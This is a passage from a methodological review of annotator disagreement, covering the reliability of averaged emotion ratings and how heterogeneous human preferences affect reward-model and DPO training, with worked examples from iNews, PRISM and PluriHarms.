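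Only about half of the surviving D3CODE effects appeared in both halves of the annotators, who rated the same comments. The others may still be real, since a real effect that only just passes the threshold in one sample has roughly an even chance of passing it in the next. For example, an interaction between living in Egypt and abusive words survived in only one half, and we can't tell from these data whether it is real.

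CTDP is a harder test because each of its three subsets has new people and new comments. No interaction between a trait and a linguistic feature survived in more than one subset. The subsets were small relative to the number of predictors, so the analysis could easily have missed modest effects. Still, the evidence that these interactions carry over to new comments is much weaker than the evidence that they carry over to new people.

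### The reliability of an average

Many projects don't need to know why annotators disagree. They want one score per item, and averaging reduces lasting reactions and noise alike. If k different people rate an item, the variance of the error in its average is (τ² + σ²)/k, so the reliability of the average is

ω² / (ω² + (τ² + σ²)/k)

Reliability is the correlation we would expect between the averages of two separate panels of k people. If r is the item share, ω²/(ω² + τ² + σ²), dividing the top and bottom by the total variance gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

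reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For iNews arousal, r is 0.131 and each post has 5.18 ratings on average, so the reliability of a post's average rating is 0.679/1.548, or 0.44. Two panels of that size would agree only moderately on which posts were more stirring. The standard error of a post's average is about 0.58 rating points, larger than the 0.51 standard deviation of the posts' true averages.

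To find how many annotators a target reliability R needs, we can solve for k:

k = R/(1 − R) × (1 − r)/r

A common target is 0.80, which makes the first fraction 4. For arousal, k is 4 × 0.869/0.131 = 26.5, so each post needs 27 annotators. Removing personal baselines first takes τ² out of the error and lowers k to 4 × 0.683/0.131 = 20.9, so each post needs 21.

Hu and Collier report only Krippendorff's alpha for the other two scales. With random assignment, alpha is close to the item share, so it can stand in for r:

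| Rating | r | Reliability with 5.18 ratings | Annotators for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.468 | 0.82 | 5 |
| Dominance | 0.203 | 0.57 | 16 |
| Arousal | 0.131 | 0.44 | 27 |
| Arousal, baselines removed | 0.161 | 0.50 | 21 |

The same five people therefore give a dependable score for how negative a post feels but a poor one for how stirring it is. The arousal result is somewhat sensitive to r. Using arousal's alpha of 0.145 as r, instead of 0.131, reduces the number of annotators needed from 27 to 24.

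iNews can compare topics well even though its averages for individual posts are too unreliable to rank them well. Based on the same variance shares, the overall average for its roughly 280 political posts has a standard error of about 0.06 points. The low reliability for single posts also limits how well a model can appear to do. A model that predicted every post's true average arousal perfectly would correlate at only √0.44, or 0.66, with the averages in the data.

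### When a reliable average describes nobody

The average of enough ratings is highly reliable even when the raters hardly agree. Kramer and colleagues repeat Hönekopp's point that with 80 raters, a correlation of 0.10 between raters gives a Cronbach's alpha (a common measure of the reliability of an average) of 0.90. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result: 80 × 0.10/(1 + 79 × 0.10) = 0.90.

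They asked students how much each face looked like the student's own mother or father. The correlation between students' ratings was 0.08, so averaging the ratings of 80 students would give a reliability of about 0.87. Another 80 students would produce nearly the same ranking, but it would be almost useless for predicting whether a face resembled any particular student's parent.

The iNews average for arousal has the same limitation. With thousands of annotators per post, its reliability would approach 1, but it would still correlate at only √0.131, or 0.36, with one reader's rating. Öhman and colleagues also point out that annotators can agree closely on an emotion label without describing the text's emotion any more accurately, for instance because they follow the same narrow instructions.

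Whether a personal reaction counts as error therefore depends on what the label is for. If the iNews residual divided in the same way as the artwork residual, a single arousal rating would have these reliabilities:

| Purpose of the rating | What counts as error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| How stirring the post is for readers in general | Baselines, lasting reactions, noise | 0.13 |
| How stirring this reader finds this post | Noise | 0.78 |

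A news site that wants to warn readers about distressing stories needs to know how readers react on average, while a system that adapts to one reader needs to know how that person reacts. Discarding the ratings furthest from the average would help the news site a little but harm the adaptive system.

Repeated ratings can separate lasting differences between annotators from passing ones, but they can't show whether a lasting difference is a perspective worth keeping or a mistake. Chew and colleagues imagine two people checking the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One of them knows medicine and answers "true" both times, while the other answers "false" both times. A repeated-rating model would record the wrong answer as a lasting reaction because it is consistent.

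Projects that want a shared label can also ask annotators to predict other people's reactions. Leder and colleagues told half of the women to judge how much other people would like each image. For faces, the item share rose from 44.7% to 50.7% and the annotator-by-item share fell from 25.7% to 19.2%. For abstract art, the item share rose only from 15.9% to 17.9%, and noise rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. People seem to have a fair idea of which faces others find attractive but little idea of which abstract paintings others like. Asking annotators how most readers would feel might therefore work for some labels and only add guesswork to others.

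### More annotators, more items or repeats

For the reliability of an item's average, a new person is always worth more than a second rating from the same person. With k people who each rate the item m times, the variance of the error is

(τ² + γ²)/k + ν²/(km)

so repeats reduce only the noise. These are the results for iNews arousal, again with the artwork split:

| Ratings of each post | Reliability |
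|---|---|
| 5 people, once each | 0.43 |
| 5 people, twice each | 0.46 |
| 5 people, unlimited repeats | 0.50 |
| 10 people, once each | 0.60 |

Even if the whole residual were noise, five people rating twice would reach only 0.55.

Giving each annotator more items helps in a different way, because it makes the person's baseline easier to remove. Most of this benefit comes from the first ten posts. By the shrinkage formula from earlier, each arousal score needs 27 people to reach 0.80 if annotators' baselines are completely unknown, about 23 if each person rates ten posts, and about 22 if each rates fifty. Beyond fifty posts, the scores barely improve.

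More items cannot make up for too few annotators when the annotators disagree about the thing being compared. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers rate how well the emojis chosen by eight language models expressed the emotion of 290 sentences. Every annotator rated every combination, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The reliability of the models' average scores is

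V_model / (V_model + V_model×annotator/k + V_model×item/n + V_rest/(kn))

with k annotators and n sentences. More sentences reduce the last two terms but not the second, which reflects differences between annotators over which models are better. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate a reliability of 0.34 for their study. With three annotators, it would stay below 0.80 however many sentences they rated, and with 290 sentences it would take 27 annotators.

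The estimate of 27 annotators is probably too low. It depends on how much the models really differ, and the calculation seems to treat the whole observed spread in their average scores as real. But that spread is smaller than we would expect from disagreement among three annotators alone. On these data, the models might not differ at all, in which case no number of annotators would produce a reliable ranking. Dropping one annotator changed the top model in two of three cases, although a conventional test that ignored differences between annotators had found 19 of the 28 pairs of models significantly different.

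Their design also shows a less demanding alternative to exact repeats. Each person rated eight sets of emojis for the same sentence, so Sadab and Sakhawat could estimate how people differed over particular sentences without asking anyone the same question twice, which avoids the memory problem. But if someone rates all eight sets in one sitting, a passing mood while reading the sentence can look like a lasting reaction.

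Rating all 2,899 iNews posts 27 times would take about 78,000 ratings, five times as many as Hu and Collier collected. The existing 15,000 would cover about 555 posts at 27 ratings each. A smaller set of posts with many ratings each is better for testing a model or making claims about particular posts. For training, more posts with a few ratings each may be better, because a model can average out some of the errors across similar posts.

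Repeat ratings are worth collecting when the goal is to predict individuals' ratings or to find out how much of the disagreement any model could explain. Having each of the 291 iNews annotators rate five randomly chosen posts again would add about 1,450 ratings, a tenth of the total, and allow the noise variance to be estimated with a standard error of about 4%. The main difficulty is getting people to return. In the two-week studies described above, 16 of 30 annotators completed both rounds of the four-task experiment, and 28 of 30 completed both rounds of the hate speech experiment. Recruiting extra people at the start would allow for dropouts, but those who return may be the more conscientious annotators, which would make the labels look steadier than they are.

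## Preference labels and reward-model training

To train a chatbot, developers often show an annotator two responses to one prompt and ask which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the responses of many language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

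A reward model learns from thousands of such choices to give any response a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

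The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been changed to output a single number. Liu and colleagues show that if this number is a weighted sum of the response's features, training amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on annotators' choices, using the same formula.

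### Why baselines cancel

Suppose that annotator i values response j at

uᵢⱼ = βxᵢ + aᵢ + qⱼ + sᵢLⱼ

where x is the annotator's age, a is their baseline, q is the quality that everyone sees in the response, L is its length in hundreds of words, and s is the annotator's own weight on length. The choice between A and B depends only on the difference:

uᵢ_A − uᵢ_B = (q_A − q_B) + sᵢ(L_A − L_B)

Age and the baseline add the same amount to both responses' scores, so they cancel when the responses are compared, as does every other persona main effect. Ann may like everything more than Dev does, but if they give the same weight to length, they have the same probability of choosing A.

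Much of what a questionnaire can predict about ratings is therefore irrelevant to choices. If Hu and Collier had asked iNews annotators which of two posts stirred them more, the annotators' baselines, including the part that persona traits explain, would not have affected the answers. Those baselines account for 0.186 of the variance in ratings. Annotators would still have disagreed, because differences between posts account for only 0.16 of the remaining variance. If reactions are normally distributed, two readers would pick the same post about 55% of the time.

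A trait can affect choices only by changing what someone values. The weight on length might be

sᵢ = w + gxᵢ + vᵢ

where w is the average weight, g is an interaction between age and length, and v is a random slope. In lme4, with age centred, this becomes:

```
glmer(chose_first ~ length_diff + age:length_diff +
        (1 + length_diff | annotator), family = binomial)
```

Here `length_diff` is the length of the first response minus the length of the second, and other features are coded the same way. If several people judge each pair in the same order, `(1 | pair)` can capture differences in quality that the features miss.

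In this model, the annotator intercept instead shifts the odds of choosing whichever response came first, so it measures a habit such as favouring the first position. Adding `age` on its own would test whether older annotators favour the first position more. A near-zero intercept variance would show that annotators have similar position habits, but not whether they value the same things.

### The people who prefer shorter answers

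Suppose annotators' weights on length are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so about 16% of annotators have a negative weight and prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers.

When two answers differ by 100 words, annotators choose the longer one about 62% of the time. A reward model with one length weight for everyone would fit this with a weight of about 0.47, as if everyone mildly preferred longer answers. A chatbot trained on that reward model would write longer answers for all its users, including the 16%.

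The pooled model also predicts individuals badly. When the answers differ by 400 words, the longer one wins about 78% of the time overall, but an annotator with a weight of −0.25 would choose it only 27% of the time, and one with a weight of 1 would choose it 98% of the time. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *MiCRo* that if groups of people have different reward functions, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of training can remove. The bound on that error grows as the groups' choice probabilities differ more.

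Recovering half of the variance in people's weights on length takes nearly 20 comparisons per person, if length differences have a standard deviation of 100 words and the other differences in quality are already known. For the arousal baselines in iNews, about four ratings were enough. A choice between two options carries less information than a seven-point rating, and comparisons between answers of similar length provide almost no information about the weight on length.

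### What single choices cannot reveal

If each annotator makes only one choice, even an unlimited number of annotators may not reveal how preferences vary. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a simple case in which half the population weights the features of a response by β and the other half by −β. The two halves cancel out, so each response in any pair wins 50% of the time, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

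The same problem affects the length example. Each of the 16% who prefer shorter answers can be paired with someone who prefers longer answers equally strongly. Replacing everyone in these pairs with people who are indifferent to length gives a population in which 32% are indifferent, 68% prefer longer answers and nobody prefers shorter ones. Every choice probability stays the same, so one choice per person can't distinguish the two populations. A model that assumes a bell curve would still produce an estimate that 16% prefer shorter answers, but that figure would come from the assumption.

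One of two solutions is to follow individuals across many comparisons, because people who prefer shorter answers will keep choosing them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this can identify the weight a person gives each feature, but it needs at least as many varied comparisons as there are weights. Reward models use thousands of features, so each person would have to make thousands of comparisons.

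The other way to learn how weights vary is to offer three responses. Suppose half the population has a weight of 2 per 100 words on length, the other half has −2, and everyone chooses between a short, a medium and a long response, 100 words apart. People in both halves rarely choose the medium one, so it gets about 12% of the choices, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent to length. More generally, one choice from three responses per person is enough to identify the distribution of weights if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the responses vary enough, and people don't systematically see different kinds of responses.

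Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. An algorithm then sorted the users into types and trained a model for each type. These are the best models' accuracies for each personality:

| Simulated personality | Choices from two | Choices from three | True types known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
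| Its opposite | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Offering three options improved results for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the models still fell well short of those trained with known types. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra information that any choice among three options provides.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that anonymous choices can even produce the wrong compromise. In their example, three equally common types of user give these values to summaries:

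| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. A choice doesn't fully show how strongly an annotator prefers one summary, so two mild votes for medium outweigh one strong vote against it. The margin is tiny, but the ranking is still wrong if the aim is the highest average value.

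Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn from anonymous choices how responses rank by average value. Linking two choices by the same person is enough to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, which allows a partial correction to DPO. This is a strong practical reason to keep annotator codes, even when the goal is one chatbot for everybody.

### Models that let annotators differ

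Some methods allow for differences between annotators, but they make different assumptions about what those differences are. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each annotator a reliability q between 0 and 1. With probability q, the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise they flip a coin:

P(A preferred to B) = q × (Bradley–Terry probability) + (1 − q)/2

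This gives less influence to people who rush or guess, which makes sense for ranking image compression methods by visual quality, one of their applications. It works poorly for the length example, where someone who consistently prefers short answers disagrees with the shared scores. The model's closest fit for this person is a random guesser with q near zero, so it would discard a clear preference as noise.

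*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) lets the strength of preferences vary. It multiplies the reward difference in DPO by a random number whose distribution is learned during training. With Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, this improved overall alignment performance by 11.2 points. On PRISM, it also increased the average margin by which the model favoured the preferred response across demographic groups. However, the multiplier is always positive, so it can make a preference weaker or stronger but can't reverse it. The method also averages over the multiplier separately for each comparison, without linking choices made by the same person. It therefore describes how decisive the choices are, but doesn't estimate a random slope for each annotator.

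MiCRo, by Shen and colleagues, learns several reward models and weights them according to the prompt. It can represent opposed preferences, but the groups it finds need not correspond to groups of people. For one of its training sets, Shen and colleagues took responses that annotators had rated on several qualities, converted the ratings for each quality into a separate set of choices between responses, and combined the sets. A group found in this data could correspond to a criterion such as brevity, which the same person might apply to one prompt and ignore for another.

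### When scores replace choices

PRISM participants also scored responses from 0 to 100. If a reward model learns from scores pooled across annotators, the annotators' baselines no longer cancel. Suppose Ann usually scores 15 points higher than Dev. She gives the weaker of two responses 70, and he gives the better one 62. The weaker response is ahead by 8 points in the raw scores, but behind by 7 after subtracting the 15-point difference from Ann's score.

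If annotators receive responses at random, baseline differences mostly add noise. They cause bias when people with high baselines tend to judge a particular kind of response. For example, if people who ask for medical advice also score generously, a reward model may learn to give medical content high scores. Taking the difference between one person's scores for two responses to the same prompt removes the baseline and preserves how much better that person rated one response than the other.

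Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates the baselines instead. He first trained a reward model on 26,876 PRISM choices, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Then, for 1,394 participants with at least six scores each, he fitted a line that converts the reward model's output into that person's scores:

score = offset + slope × reward + residual

The offset is the personal baseline, and the slope measures how far the person's scores spread as the reward changes. PEBS shrinks both towards the population average. Raj compared four versions by predicting held-out scores from the same people:

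| Conversion from reward to score | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A line for each person, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A line for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

PEBS reduces the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone, with a 95% interval of 7.6% to 9.4%. Most of the gain comes from giving each person their own line, and shrinkage adds the remaining 0.4 points. When Raj held out whole conversations, a harder test, the reduction was 5.9%. P-GenRM, which assigns people to learned user types, achieved 8.1% on that test but needs more computation for each prediction. On PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, PEBS reduced the error by 9.7%.

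PEBS improved predictions for 72% of annotators and worsened them for 28%. Raj recommends using the common line for annotators with fewer than five scores, since PEBS did worse than the common line with around three scores. Shrinkage with the correct variances should not do worse on average, so the variance estimates or the fitted lines were probably too inaccurate with so little data.

Nearly all the improvement comes from personal offsets, which alone reduce the error by 7.5%. Personal slopes alone reduce it by 0.7%. PEBS cannot improve predictions of which response someone prefers, because the offset cancels when two responses are compared and a positive slope never reverses their order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% both with PEBS and with the common line.

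PEBS did somewhat improve the predicted choice probabilities. The Bradley–Terry loss, which penalises confident mistakes, fell by 5.7% on average, although the median change was close to zero. The slopes must be responsible for the gain, because offsets cancel here too. They make predictions more confident for some people and less confident for others. Raj instead attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets.

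### How much PRISM annotators differ

Raj's estimates also show how large baseline differences between annotators can be in preference data. The annotator offsets have a variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale, and the residual standard deviation is 23.5 points. If the residual excludes the offsets, annotators account for 17% of the variance that the reward model leaves unexplained (115.7/(115.7 + 23.5²)). If it includes them, as Raj's description suggests, the share is 21%. Both figures are close to the shares for arousal in iNews (21%) and offensiveness in POPQUORN (24%), which also exclude differences between items.

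The PRISM share is less certain because participants scored responses in their own conversations, so a participant's high offset could partly reflect better responses. PluriHarms avoids this problem by using a crossed design, in which everyone rated the same prompts.

Recorded traits again explained little. Raj compared the fitted offsets and slopes across groups defined by age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only the effect of gender on the offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. This result concerns how people use the scale, and does not show whether traits predict what people value in a response, which is what matters for their choices. Testing that requires trait-by-feature interactions.

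### Error, values or answers made up on the spot

Researchers disagree about what it means when annotators prefer different responses. The traditional view is that disagreement is error around a shared judgement. This is reasonable for the question about the South African president, where one response names the wrong person. In such cases, averaging more votes or giving less weight to careless annotators should bring the labels closer to the right answer.

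Shirali et al. and Shen et al. both start from the view that people want different things, so averaging their votes hides real preferences. Shen et al. want to adapt responses to the user, while Shirali et al. look for the best single policy and note that shared standards of truth or safety may matter more than personal taste.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that both sides assume too much, because some annotators have no preference to measure. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on topics they had never considered, and gave different ones when asked again. Other people form a real but temporary judgement from whatever the question brings to mind. They want projects to check for such answers before deciding how to combine annotators' responses.

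Some annotators gave very different scores when they rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, one annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, another gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same help.

In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical content had scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference, 32% reflected a judgement made on the spot, 9% reflected a problem such as misreading, and one case reflected a real but unsettled view.

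These percentages describe only answers that had already changed by 15 points or more, so they don't show how common missing preferences are in PRISM as a whole. PRISM participants also saw responses from several models, and some of the changes could have occurred because they scored the greeting relative to the other responses. For example, a participant could reasonably give the same greeting 100 beside a broken reply and 50 beside a warmer one.

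Ghafouri and colleagues also find that inconsistency affects the overall labels in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The limited scale could also explain this result. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to differ by 15 points, so strict annotators will tend to look consistent. Filtering by consistency could then remove annotators whose more lenient opinions are real. Removing the same number of annotators at random would show how many verdicts change simply because there are fewer annotators.

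They also fitted a mixed model to see whether demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioural traits predict who is inconsistent. The traits explained little or none of the variance, and adding them hardly reduced the unexplained differences between participants. A project therefore can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting people with particular traits.

One objection is that better noise models could account for all of this. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model describes a mild preference, with a score difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading when a person is weighing real considerations, but reject it when the person has no view or when the answer depends on wording that a reward model should ignore. The disagreement is partly about how to treat unstable answers, and no statistical model can settle that.

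### What a mixed model can tell apart

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which explanations the data can separate. Suppose a comparison splits 50–50. Anonymous choices are consistent with all three of these extreme cases:

| Cause of the split | Same person chooses differently when asked again | Chooses "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 0% | 0% |
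| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 100% |

Repeated choices by the same annotators separate camps with firm preferences from annotators who are wavering or guessing, just as repeated ratings separate lasting reactions from noise. A "no preference" option separates wavering from guessing. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, under their model, telling all three apart requires both repeated choices and this option, and they confirm the result on simulated data. The proof assumes that people without a preference choose at random when forced to pick, and choose "no preference" when it is offered. In practice, some may still pick a side to seem helpful.

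Measuring lasting disagreement on a single comparison takes many annotators. If 100 annotators each judge the comparison twice, the estimate, which runs from 0 to 1, has a standard error of about 0.1. A mixed model can be more precise because it combines many comparisons, but only for differences that follow features in the model. If the data include annotator codes, random slopes for answer length can show that some people consistently prefer shorter answers.

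As with ratings, repeated labels can't show why a difference between annotators persists. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive. Both would answer consistently, and the model would estimate different weights on information and warmth for them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these people may share values but have understood the question differently. Clearer instructions would fix this, whereas personalising the chatbot would preserve the misunderstanding. Researchers can check for such misunderstandings by interviewing annotators or by asking about informativeness and warmth separately.

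The model also cannot separate careless answers from opinions made up on the spot if both vary from one occasion to the next. Attention checks, response times and tests of whether answers change with the wording may help.

### What a preference dataset must record

Each of these analyses depends on information that a project has to collect at the time of labelling:

| Record | What it makes possible |
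|---|---|
| A persistent code for each annotator | Linking one person's choices, to estimate random slopes |
| Both responses in full, and the order in which they appeared | Measuring feature differences and position habits |
| Each annotator's score for each response, if they gave scores | Correcting baselines and measuring the strength of preferences |
| Persona answers linked to the code | Testing whether traits change what people value |
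| A "no preference" option | Separating ties from weak preferences |
| Some identical comparisons in a later session | Separating lasting preferences from passing ones |
| Some comparisons with different wording, and the exact instructions | Detecting answers that depend on how the question was asked |

Each annotator also needs enough comparisons in which the responses differ in the feature of interest, and their order should be random. PRISM has persistent codes, scores and detailed profiles. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, alternative wordings or timing information needed for their checks. These additions need not cover the whole dataset. Saravanan and colleagues propose repeating comparisons in a small subset and collecting ordinary choices for the rest.
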